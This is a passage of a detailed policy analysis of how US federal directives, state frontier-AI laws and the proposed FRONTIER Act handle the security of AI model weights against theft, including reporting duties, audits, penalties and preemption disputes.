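That rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts it will take effect in early 2027. The government could rely on it more than on the task force's offer of leniency to learn about stolen weights, because Congress created the duty and a president cannot revoke it. But, like Biden's reporting duty, it sets no security standard, and a company that never noticed a theft would have nothing to report.

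A developer has no security regulator either. The Commerce Department licenses exports, and its testing centre examines models under voluntary agreements, but neither regularly inspects how a company protects its own weights. When Colonial shut down, a 2007 law already required TSA to review the security plans of the 100 most critical pipeline operators and inspect their important facilities, as TSA explains in a later directive. TSA therefore knew which operators to contact and had some idea of how secure they were. The government could easily identify the AI developers, since Commerce counted no more than 15 companies above its reporting thresholds in 2024. Judging whether one of them could stop a foreign intelligence service would be harder, because the government would need inspectors who know more about security than the staff of a water agency did.

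The Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule shows how much an existing system helps. A 2002 statute already required ports and ships to keep security plans. The Coast Guard later proposed cybersecurity requirements, took comments and published a final rule in January 2025. The rule adds cybersecurity duties for the operators already covered and phases them in until July 2027. TSA's rule is still a proposal. For AI developers, an agency would have to create a requirement to keep security plans before it could add cybersecurity duties to it.

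The government does have one fast tool, the Commerce Department's is-informed letter. It works much like a TSA directive, but it controls exports, and no outside board has to ratify it within 90 days. Agencies can also skip public comment on an ordinary rule when they have good cause, such as an emergency, but only if a statute already lets them make the rule.

Without a statute, an administration would therefore be tempted to do what the EPA did and announce that an old rule already contains the new duty. Commerce could, for example, reinterpret its export regulations to cover poorly protected servers. Developers would argue, as the three states could, that this was a new requirement presented as an explanation of the old rule, and they would have more money for the case than a rural water utility.

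If Congress gave an agency a power like TSA's over AI developers, the pipeline operators' first complaint would be a more serious problem for them. Developers often train and run models on cloud companies' machines, and a secret directive on protecting weights would be hard to obey if a developer could not show it to the cloud company.

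## How long presidential directives on AI security have lasted

Five directives on AI security ended between January 2025 and June 2026, each after less than two years. By contrast, TSA has kept its pipeline directives in force since 2021 by renewing them under a statute that no president can revoke.

| Directive | Issued | Ended | Days | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (reports on weight security) | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | 448 | President Trump revoked it on his first day in office |
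| National Security Memorandum 25 (AI in defence and intelligence) | 24 October 2024 | 5 June 2026 | 589 | Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (export of chips and weights) | 13 January 2025 | 13 May 2025 | 120 | Commerce stopped enforcing it but left it on the books |
| Executive Order 14141 (data centres on federal land) | 14 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 190 | Trump revoked it in an order that took its place |
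| Export letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 18 | Commerce withdrew it in another letter |

The US Code's editorial notes, which CustomsMobile reproduces, give the same dates for the two executive orders. The count for the Diffusion Rule starts on the day it took effect, two days before the government published it.

Trump's administration ended all four Biden directives. Order 14110 ended on his first day in office, the Diffusion Rule lasted 113 days into his term, Order 14141 lasted 184, and National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) lasted 501. Trump had also told his national security adviser on his first day to review every Biden national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind, so the recommendations were due by early March 2025. NSM-25 probably lasted longer because it mostly instructed the government's own agencies, which needed new rules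 before they could drop the old ones. Companies had little reason to lobby against it. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) quotes the White House's complaint that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption".

### How each kind of instrument ends

A president can end an executive order or memorandum by signing another one, without giving notice or reasons. Trump ended the reporting duty on model weights by revoking Order 14110 in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda. In the opening paragraph, Trump blames diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy for the damage he wants to repair, and he gives no reason that concerns AI.

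Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo what agencies did under it. Trump told two White House councils to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. In March 2025, he also notified Congress that the cyber emergency President Obama declared in 2015, which Order 14110 had built on, remained in effect. A later president could use that emergency again without declaring a new one.

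A final rule is normally harder to remove. The agency has to repeat the rulemaking process and explain the change, and a court can reinstate the rule if the explanation is poor. The agency can also leave the rule in place and tell its staff not to enforce it, which courts rarely review. Commerce can withdraw an is-informed letter by sending another. A contract ends according to its terms. Only Congress can repeal a statute, although it sometimes sets an expiry date in advance, as it did for most of the Defense Production Act.

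### The rule that Commerce never repealed

Commerce ended the Diffusion Rule's practical effect after 120 days without repealing it. Both revoked executive orders lasted longer, even though a published rule should have been harder to remove.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the only step that took effect at once was Under Secretary Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule. Most of the rule's requirements did not apply yet, so nobody had paid a penalty or received a licence under it. BIS argued that the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and harm relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, but it did not have to defend those reasons in court. The companies with the most at stake were unlikely to sue to keep the rule. Nvidia,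 the leading maker of AI chips, had opposed it from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress can then vote it down. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement.

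GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) ruled against Commerce on the enforcement policy. Agencies often choose which violations to pursue first, but Commerce had told every company at once that the rule would not apply. GAO treated that as a change in the companies' obligations, and noted that Commerce had predicted a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO also found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal the rule, so it was still legally in effect a year after its announced rescission.

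The Senate printed the decision in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress. Congress could overturn the non-enforcement policy with a joint resolution, but only if the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto, so the decision put little pressure on the administration.

The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act, and Pillsbury advises companies to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule while enforcement is suspended. A developer that sent covered weights abroad without a licence because it trusted the press release may have broken the rule, and a later administration could decide to enforce it. A court might well protect a company that had relied on the government's own announcement. An under secretary can also tell officials to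 resume enforcement as easily as to suspend it.

Commerce could probably have repealed the Diffusion Rule properly without much delay. GAO cited ordinary notice and comment, but the Export Control Reform Act largely exempts export controls from that procedure. BIS used the exemption to put the rule into force before publishing it, and could have used it again for the repeal. The promised replacement has also been slow. According to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, citing Reuters, Commerce sent a draft rule on AI hardware to the White House for review in late February 2026, and the draft soon disappeared from the tracking system without explanation. An official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage.

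### What outlasted the directives

Much of the voluntary work continued after Order 14110 was revoked, including NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements never covered every frontier developer and did not require anyone to publish the test results. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) describes nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government, a period that includes the revocation. Researchers at the government's testing centre were still working in June 2026, when they examined Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The centre's survival doesn't show how many of its experienced staff stayed.

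Revoking Order 14110 did not withdraw the voluntary advice that NIST had issued under it, but the White House used NSPM-11 to rescind both NSM-25 and "associated guidance".

The Congressional Research Service notes that some of Order 14110's tasks reappeared in Trump's June 2026 order. Both orders, for example, told agencies to use AI tools to defend government systems. Trump's order left out the compulsory part for companies, which had required developers to report how they protect their model weights.

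The controls in the June 12 letter lasted 18 days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew them in writing, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Commerce tied the withdrawal to commitments from Anthropic. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the company agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

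Anthropic also announced that it would give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, lend them staff and provide computing power for their research. These promises apply to models that did not exist when Lutnick sent the letter. They mostly concern misuse, although a promise to report security risks could cover an attempt to steal model weights. A court would have trouble reviewing the arrangement, because the formal restriction has ended and the company describes what remains as collaboration.

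### Protecting developers under NSM-25 and NSPM-11

Both memoranda offered private developers government help with security but could not compel them to accept it. They differ mainly in the threat they emphasise.

NSM-25 treated foreign spying on American AI companies as a priority for the intelligence agencies. It directed them to improve how they identify such threats and to find the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign government could disrupt or compromise. It also defined "critical technical artifacts" as information that would let someone else recreate or use a model at much lower cost, explicitly including model weights.

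NSPM-11 has no equivalent term and names only distillation. Its instruction on intelligence collection covers the AI that foreign countries are building, while NSM-25 also covered what they were trying to take. However, The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* treats the passage on willing companies as covering efforts to steal models as well as replicate them.

The newer memorandum is more practical about the help it offers developers, listing staff vetting, joint tests and work on data centres. The work on data centres addresses a real danger, since Iranian drone strikes cut power to Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates earlier in 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change of memorandum as a move from cautious governance to fast adoption. That description fits the instructions to the armed forces better than the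 offer to developers, which remained voluntary.

### Whether short lives matter

A developer that wants a highly secure facility has to plan years ahead. Biden's land order aimed to have its data centres running by the end of 2027, almost three years after he signed it, but the order lasted 190 days. Critics of government by directive can argue that companies won't commit money over several years to satisfy a requirement that may end before the building opens. For example, a data centre operator that spent early to meet the Diffusion Rule's security conditions gained no advantage from the rule, while one that waited until the second week of May 2025 could avoid the expense. Operators who remember that will be tempted to wait next time.

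After Commerce lifted the restrictions, Anthropic made a related complaint about control over releases. It asked for a "durable, transparent process" and for rules "codified in strong regulation" that apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic has an interest in its rivals facing the same rules, but it also had reason to want more predictable ones, since it had just lost its two best models because of a letter.

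The argument for making directives easy to reverse is that the government will make mistakes about a technology that changes this quickly, and should be able to correct them. Kessler called the Biden administration's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". If he was right about the Diffusion Rule, ending it before companies had to comply did less harm than waiting for Congress would have. The letter to Anthropic may be a better example. The report behind it included a demonstration by Fable 5 of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If those tests are sound, the letter was probably an overreaction. Commerce reversed it far sooner than Congress could have repealed a statute.

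The evidence for this defence is limited. Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking Order 14110, and about sixteen months later he signed an order that repeated some of its tasks. Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule without introducing a new control on weights to replace it. The department never described the letter as a mistake, and credited Anthropic's commitments for the change. An easily reversed policy can be updated as the technology changes, but these reversals followed changes of president and private negotiations at least as closely.

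A government can impose a duty that is both lasting and flexible. TSA rewrote its pipeline directive in 2022, when operators found the original too prescriptive, but kept them under an enforceable duty throughout. Pipeline companies could not predict every technical detail, but they could expect some requirement to remain and budget for it. By contrast, when Trump revoked Order 14110, he removed the duty entirely.

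There appears to be no public evidence that any developer raised or cut its security spending because of one of these revocations. Developers do not normally publish what they spend on protecting model weights, so outsiders would find it hard to see a change. The reporting duty had set no minimum level of security, so a company could stop reporting in January 2025 and keep all its defences.

Anthropic's delay in training its next model suggests that other motives can be strong. In the month before it launched Fable 5, the company had also moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse. Those safeguards were meant to stop customers from misusing the model, which is a different problem from theft.

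## State laws on weight security and the federal order against state AI laws

No president can revoke a state statute. Since September 2025, three states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that make the largest developers publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased model weights, whether or not they sell to the government. None of the laws sets a minimum level of security, so a developer largely decides for itself how much protection it must provide. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025.

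### What the three statutes require

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

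New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects but requires a description "in detail". Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's wording on weights and adds an annual audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security plan due | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
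| Duty on weights | Describe security for unreleased weights and follow the description | The same, "in detail" | The same as California, with an annual independent audit |
| Duty to report a theft | Only if it causes death or bodily injury, within 15 days | Same condition, within 72 hours | Same condition, within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
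| Who can sue for the penalty | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

All three laws cover the same companies. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to write a security plan, and the penalties in the table apply only to them. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars and trained a model above the threshold, but sold almost nothing, would need no plan, although a thief could do as much damage with its weights as with a large developer's.

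Another gap is that the statutes do not define "unreleased." Most leading developers sell access to a model without publishing its weights. A company could argue that launching a model this way releases its weights, so its plan can ignore them. A state attorney general would answer that the weights are still unreleased because customers never received them, and that is the better reading.

New York enacted something close to a duty to secure weights, then replaced it about three months later with a duty to describe how a company secures them. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that favours stricter rules. A judge could have applied that standard by comparing a company's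 defences with those of its competitors. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, signing the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amendment replaced the original article with a version of California's law.

### How much a self-written plan protects

A developer with $2 billion in revenue could publish a plan that makes three promises about its unreleased weights: staff log in with a password and a second factor, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and a manager reviews the list of people with access every January. These measures roughly match RAND's SL1, which should stop amateurs. If the company keeps its promises, it probably complies with SB 53, even though a competent criminal group could copy its best model.

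California's attorney general might argue that such a thin document is not a frontier AI framework. The statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", including dangers that arise from how a developer stores a model. But it does not specify how much mitigation is enough. New York's requirement of detail would be more effective against a short plan, though the company could satisfy it by describing the same weak practices at greater length.

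The penalties also encourage companies to make modest commitments. If a rival publishes a commitment to SL4, with four independent layers of defence, and one layer fails for a month, the rival has broken the law and the first company has not, even though the rival's weights are still much harder to steal. The rival's lawyers may well advise it to promise less next time. A company can weaken its plan at any point if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it does not need an official to approve the justification.

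A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Fines could add up, because the three laws do not clearly cap the total for a continuing violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even so, few companies of this size would rebuild a data centre to avoid a fine.

The laws still matter because they turn a company's own policy into a legal duty. Before them, a developer could drop a voluntary security policy without telling anyone. The FTC could act against a company that broke a public promise, but only if the company had chosen to make one. The state laws require large developers to make such promises. They also ban materially false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its plan, so the developer in the example could not advertise its three measures as protection against foreign spies.

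California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report that their employer has broken the law, which helps the states' attorneys general find out about violations. This would probably protect an engineer who guards weights and tells the state that nobody did the January review. New York's act has no such protection. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California also lets these employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, although only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties.

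Publishing every detail of a company's defences would help a thief, so all three laws let developers redact their plans to protect their cybersecurity. Outsiders may therefore see only a few general sentences about weights. In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will see the unredacted plan, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. To prevent leaks, the company can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying.

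The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the statute and its own plan, and assesses its internal controls. The audit does not measure the plan against an outside standard such as SL3, so the company with three weak promises could pass every year. If the company broke them and the auditor found out, the auditor could recommend better procedures. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state cannot order the developer to accept the recommendations.

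The duty to report incidents does even less about theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and quietly ran them on its own computers, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states, because nobody would have died or been injured. The proposed federal rule on cyber incidents would probably cover that theft, if it takes effect.

New York could improve its law somewhat without a new statute. The office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules, require more reporting and make companies send it their frameworks, so it could demand specific facts about weight security, such as how many people have access to the weights. It probably could not set a minimum level of security, because the act is about transparency. New York and Illinois also make large developers disclose their main owners, which might reveal a foreign investor with influence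 over the company.

### What the December 2025 order tells agencies to do

President Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had refused to stop the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to put similar language into a defence bill, which also failed, as Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, recounts. Trump signed the order on 11 December. It is addressed to federal agencies:

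- The Justice Department must challenge state AI laws in court, as violations of the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce and of other federal law. A litigation task force does this work.
- The Commerce Department must review state AI laws and identify the ones it considers too burdensome.
- Agencies must look for ways to withhold federal money from states with such laws, including leftover funds from a broadband programme and discretionary grants.
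- The FTC must issue a policy statement warning states not to "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models".

The FTC instruction has little bearing on weight security, because a plan for protecting model weights does not change what the model tells its users. The other three instructions could affect the state frontier AI laws.

### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. The federal law has to be the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or a rule that an agency makes with power Congress gave it, so a president's instruction to his staff cannot override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas*, the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas's rules of court procedure.

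Agencies carrying out the order face the same limit. Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, relies on *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). After Oregon's voters allowed doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to some dying patients, the Justice Department issued a rule interpreting the federal drugs statute to forbid it. The Supreme Court ruled against the department because Congress had not clearly given it that power. Sylvain argues that no existing statute comes close to addressing state regulation of AI, so an attack by the Justice Department or the FTC would probably be "dead on arrival".

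Sylvain is right about preemption but too confident about lawsuits in general. Even without a federal AI statute, the Justice Department can argue that a state law violates the Constitution itself. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts read that grant as a limit on how far states may burden such commerce. Sylvain concedes that this argument defeated a New York law on online pornography three decades ago, but he answers that companies can now tailor their services to customers in each state.

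A developer cannot guard its weights for Californians only, so California would do better to argue that the burden is small. One detailed plan could satisfy all three states, and most of the companies would want such a plan anyway. The Supreme Court has also made it harder to challenge state laws for burdening interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected such a challenge to California's restrictions on pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. A challenger might do better to claim that requiring a company to publish its plan compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. If that claim succeeded, a state might still be able to require the plan but not its publication.

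Withholding money is also harder than ordering agencies to withhold it, because agencies can add only the conditions that Congress allows. Judges have been willing to intervene early. In September 2026, a federal court in Virginia temporarily barred the administration from cutting off more than $10 million to an association of state motor vehicle agencies if it declines to hand over drivers' data, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). The case did not involve AI, but it concerned the same kind of pressure.

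California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If the Pentagon bought a model under a contract that forbade the developer to publish anything about how it guards that model, the contract would override the law's duty to publish. The president can therefore limit SB 53 more through a contract than through the December order.

### Lawsuits since the order

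Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the litigation task force on 9 January 2026. The administration's best-documented moves against state laws since then have concerned subjects other than weight security. In July it published a proposal that singled out Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions against particular groups. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the law.

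In August the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota over the state's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. A federal judge was still considering whether to block the ban when *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) described the hearing on 20 August. By late November the department did not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

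On 13 October Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, merged the task force into a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Blanche's memorandum mostly concerns misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, but the new group also coordinates the civil lawsuits that the department brings, so it could still sue a state. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the new group's impact remains to be seen.

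Such a suit might be awkward. Stephen Weiss, one of the group's leaders, said the department wants to strengthen routine reporting on AI's risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards, which is much the same as what New York and Illinois require of large developers.

The order has not visibly deterred the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order. In May 2026, SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)). Florida, whose governor is a Republican, sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a court to bar it from developing new models without safety guardrails.

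### One national rule or fifty

The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant state ones", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The administration argues that AI companies competing with China should not have to follow different rules in each state. The argument has some force, since legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI-related bills by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

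The argument for a single federal standard is stronger for weight security than for most AI policy. When a foreign government steals a model, the damage is not confined to one state, and states have no intelligence agencies to warn developers about the thieves. A federal regulator with access to federal intelligence could set a better standard than three states could separately.

But the three frontier laws differ little. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed this common model as a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". Its support is a mixed recommendation, since a company that writes its own security plan has little reason to oppose a law that requires it to follow that plan. The remaining differences, such as reporting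 deadlines and Illinois's audit, add little burden for a company that meets the strictest version.

The administration's larger difficulty is that it has no national rule to offer in place of the state laws. An October article by Slaughter and May confirms that no comprehensive federal AI law exists and that the June order on frontier models is voluntary. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported.

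On 24 September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026)). They asked for mandatory safety testing and uniform incident reports. They also want states to be able to keep their own laws and add to the national standard, whereas the administration wants a standard that replaces state laws. If Congress blocked the state laws before agreeing on a federal law, large developers would lose the only statutory duty they now have to plan for the security of their model weights.

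## Bills to write weight security into federal law

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, comes closer than any other bill in Congress to creating a general federal duty to protect model weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and by 1 December it had not reached a floor vote. Its main advance over the state laws is that it would let a federal agency set minimum requirements for a developer's security plan.

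### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the state laws. The count includes the computing a developer uses for the original training run and for later fine-tuning. The bill then sorts developers by what they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Duties that affect weights |
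|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold | Report theft of weights or unauthorised access to them |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a security plan, hire an auditor every year, register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Pay a licensed outside body to judge whether its protections are adequate |

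The state laws exempt start-ups that have spent billions but sold little. The proposed federal law would require such a start-up to have a security plan once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

Commerce could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, a developer might build a model as dangerous as today's best with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The bill would not cover that developer until Congress amended it.

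### From a published plan to a minimum standard

A large developer would have a year from enactment to write, publish and start following a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework would have to explain how the company handles "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" covers models that a company has launched but only sells access to, which the state laws' term "unreleased" leaves out.

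Section 3 of the bill also tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue regulations within 180 days "establishing minimum requirements" for frameworks. Without these requirements, a company could comply while promising very little. The regulations must address every subject on the bill's list, including weights, and the Under Secretary must review them each year. They could, for instance, require every framework to commit to the measures in RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees.

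Developers could argue that the Under Secretary has no such power. The bill requires a framework to include "information relating to how" a company secures its weights, so a minimum requirement might govern only how much the company has to explain. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would help them because it describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The government would reply that Congress would be unlikely to order minimum requirements that a company could meet by describing bad security in detail. The government has the stronger argument, but judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The sponsors could settle the point by adding one sentence to the bill.

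A second gap concerns penalties. According to the summary, frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. Section 4 requires developers to write a framework but doesn't include that condition, and its penalties apply to violations of "this section". A developer whose framework met the list in section 4 but not Commerce's regulations could argue that it can't be fined. A court would probably read the two sections together, but a cross-reference would remove the doubt.

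The annual audit, like the one in Illinois, would mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework. For very large developers, licensed bodies that the bill calls independent verification organisations would also judge, at least every six months, whether the framework itself is adequate.

A verifier would pass a developer if the expected benefits of its model outweighed its catastrophic risk, so it could approve weak defences around a model that was useful enough. The bill also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and involved the model helping to make a weapon, acting criminally without human oversight, or escaping control. The definition covers how a developer stores its model, so it would include careless storage that could let a terrorist group steal a model and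 build a pathogen with it. It probably would not include theft by a foreign company that only wanted to catch up commercially.

If a verifier recommends corrective action, the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or plans to do. The bill does not directly order the developer to follow the recommendation, though Commerce's regulations may require it in some circumstances.

### After a theft

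Suppose that on a Monday morning a very large developer discovers that an unknown server received a full copy of its newest model over the weekend. The three state laws would not require it to tell the state, because nobody has been hurt. The FRONTIER Act treats "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" weights as a critical safety incident whether or not harm follows. Several deadlines would then apply:

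- The developer must report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that the theft happened.
- If the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.
- The Under Secretary must review the report and may require an extra assessment by the outside verifier.
- If the verifier decides that its last favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report with corrective actions. The developer then has seven days to answer, and the verifier seven more to judge the answer. The developer must send Commerce its response and the verifier's opinion within 21 days of receiving the report.
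- If the verifier decides that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that he can consider an emergency order.

A developer below the top tier would have only the two reporting duties, because it has no verifier. A start-up too small to need a security plan would still have to report a theft.

The bill would require the Under Secretary to restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. It would not require Commerce to alert the FBI, the NSA or other developers that might be using the software the thieves exploited. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, and Congress and the President would get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2028. Secrecy protects a developer that has not yet fixed the weakness, but it also withholds a warning that competitors could use.

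The definition may also produce too many reports. It covers any unauthorised access, so an engineer who opened a weights file without permission and closed it again would trigger the 72-hour deadline. Reporting would start only once Commerce had built a confidential channel, which it would have 180 days to do.

Losing the weights would not itself break the law, so a company that followed its framework and reported the theft on time would owe nothing. A company that hid the theft could owe up to $1 million a day, or $100 million for 100 days. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could also ask a court for an injunction. This may matter more than a fine to a rich company, because a judge could order it to put in place the protections it promised in its framework.

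### Emergency orders and the President

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He could define the restriction by "specified safeguards or security measures", so he could order a developer to stop training a model until it had moved the weights to an isolated network. Such an order would come close to the imagined order to reach SL4, but he could issue it only in an emergency and to a named company.

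The power is less useful once a thief has a copy of a model, because an order to the developer does not stop the thief from running it. It also may not cover a finished model that a developer is only storing on a badly guarded server. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions storage, but the power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use.

An order would start as provisional, taking effect when the developer received it and lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which Commerce would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison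 for up to ten years.

Under these rules, Commerce could not have handled the June letter to Anthropic as it did. It would have had to tell the company what the danger was and what would end the restriction, and to notify Congress within three days. But the bill requires publication only of final orders, and it bars most court challenges until a final order is issued. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so they might still have ended before the public learned much or a judge ruled.

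Section 8 would also be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken on that ground outside Section 8 would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. To avoid these restrictions, the government could give another reason, such as a risk that Chinese military intelligence would use the model. A court would then have to decide whether fear of catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

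### What would happen to the state laws

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, which would weaken a state's argument that the word "new" protects laws already in force. The ban has no delayed start, but the federal duty to publish a framework begins a year after enactment. Read literally, the bill could free large developers from their state duties on weight security for up to a year before the federal ones applied.

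The ban may also have an unintended gap. A state law that required developers to meet a fixed level of security, but required no disclosure, audit or report, doesn't clearly fall into any of the three areas. A state might then be able to require SL3 but not to make a company publish its plan.

Trahan has since changed her mind about the ban. On 19 November she released an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later she had not published the new text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

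### How the other bills compare

The June discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, and four other measures, approach the problem differently.

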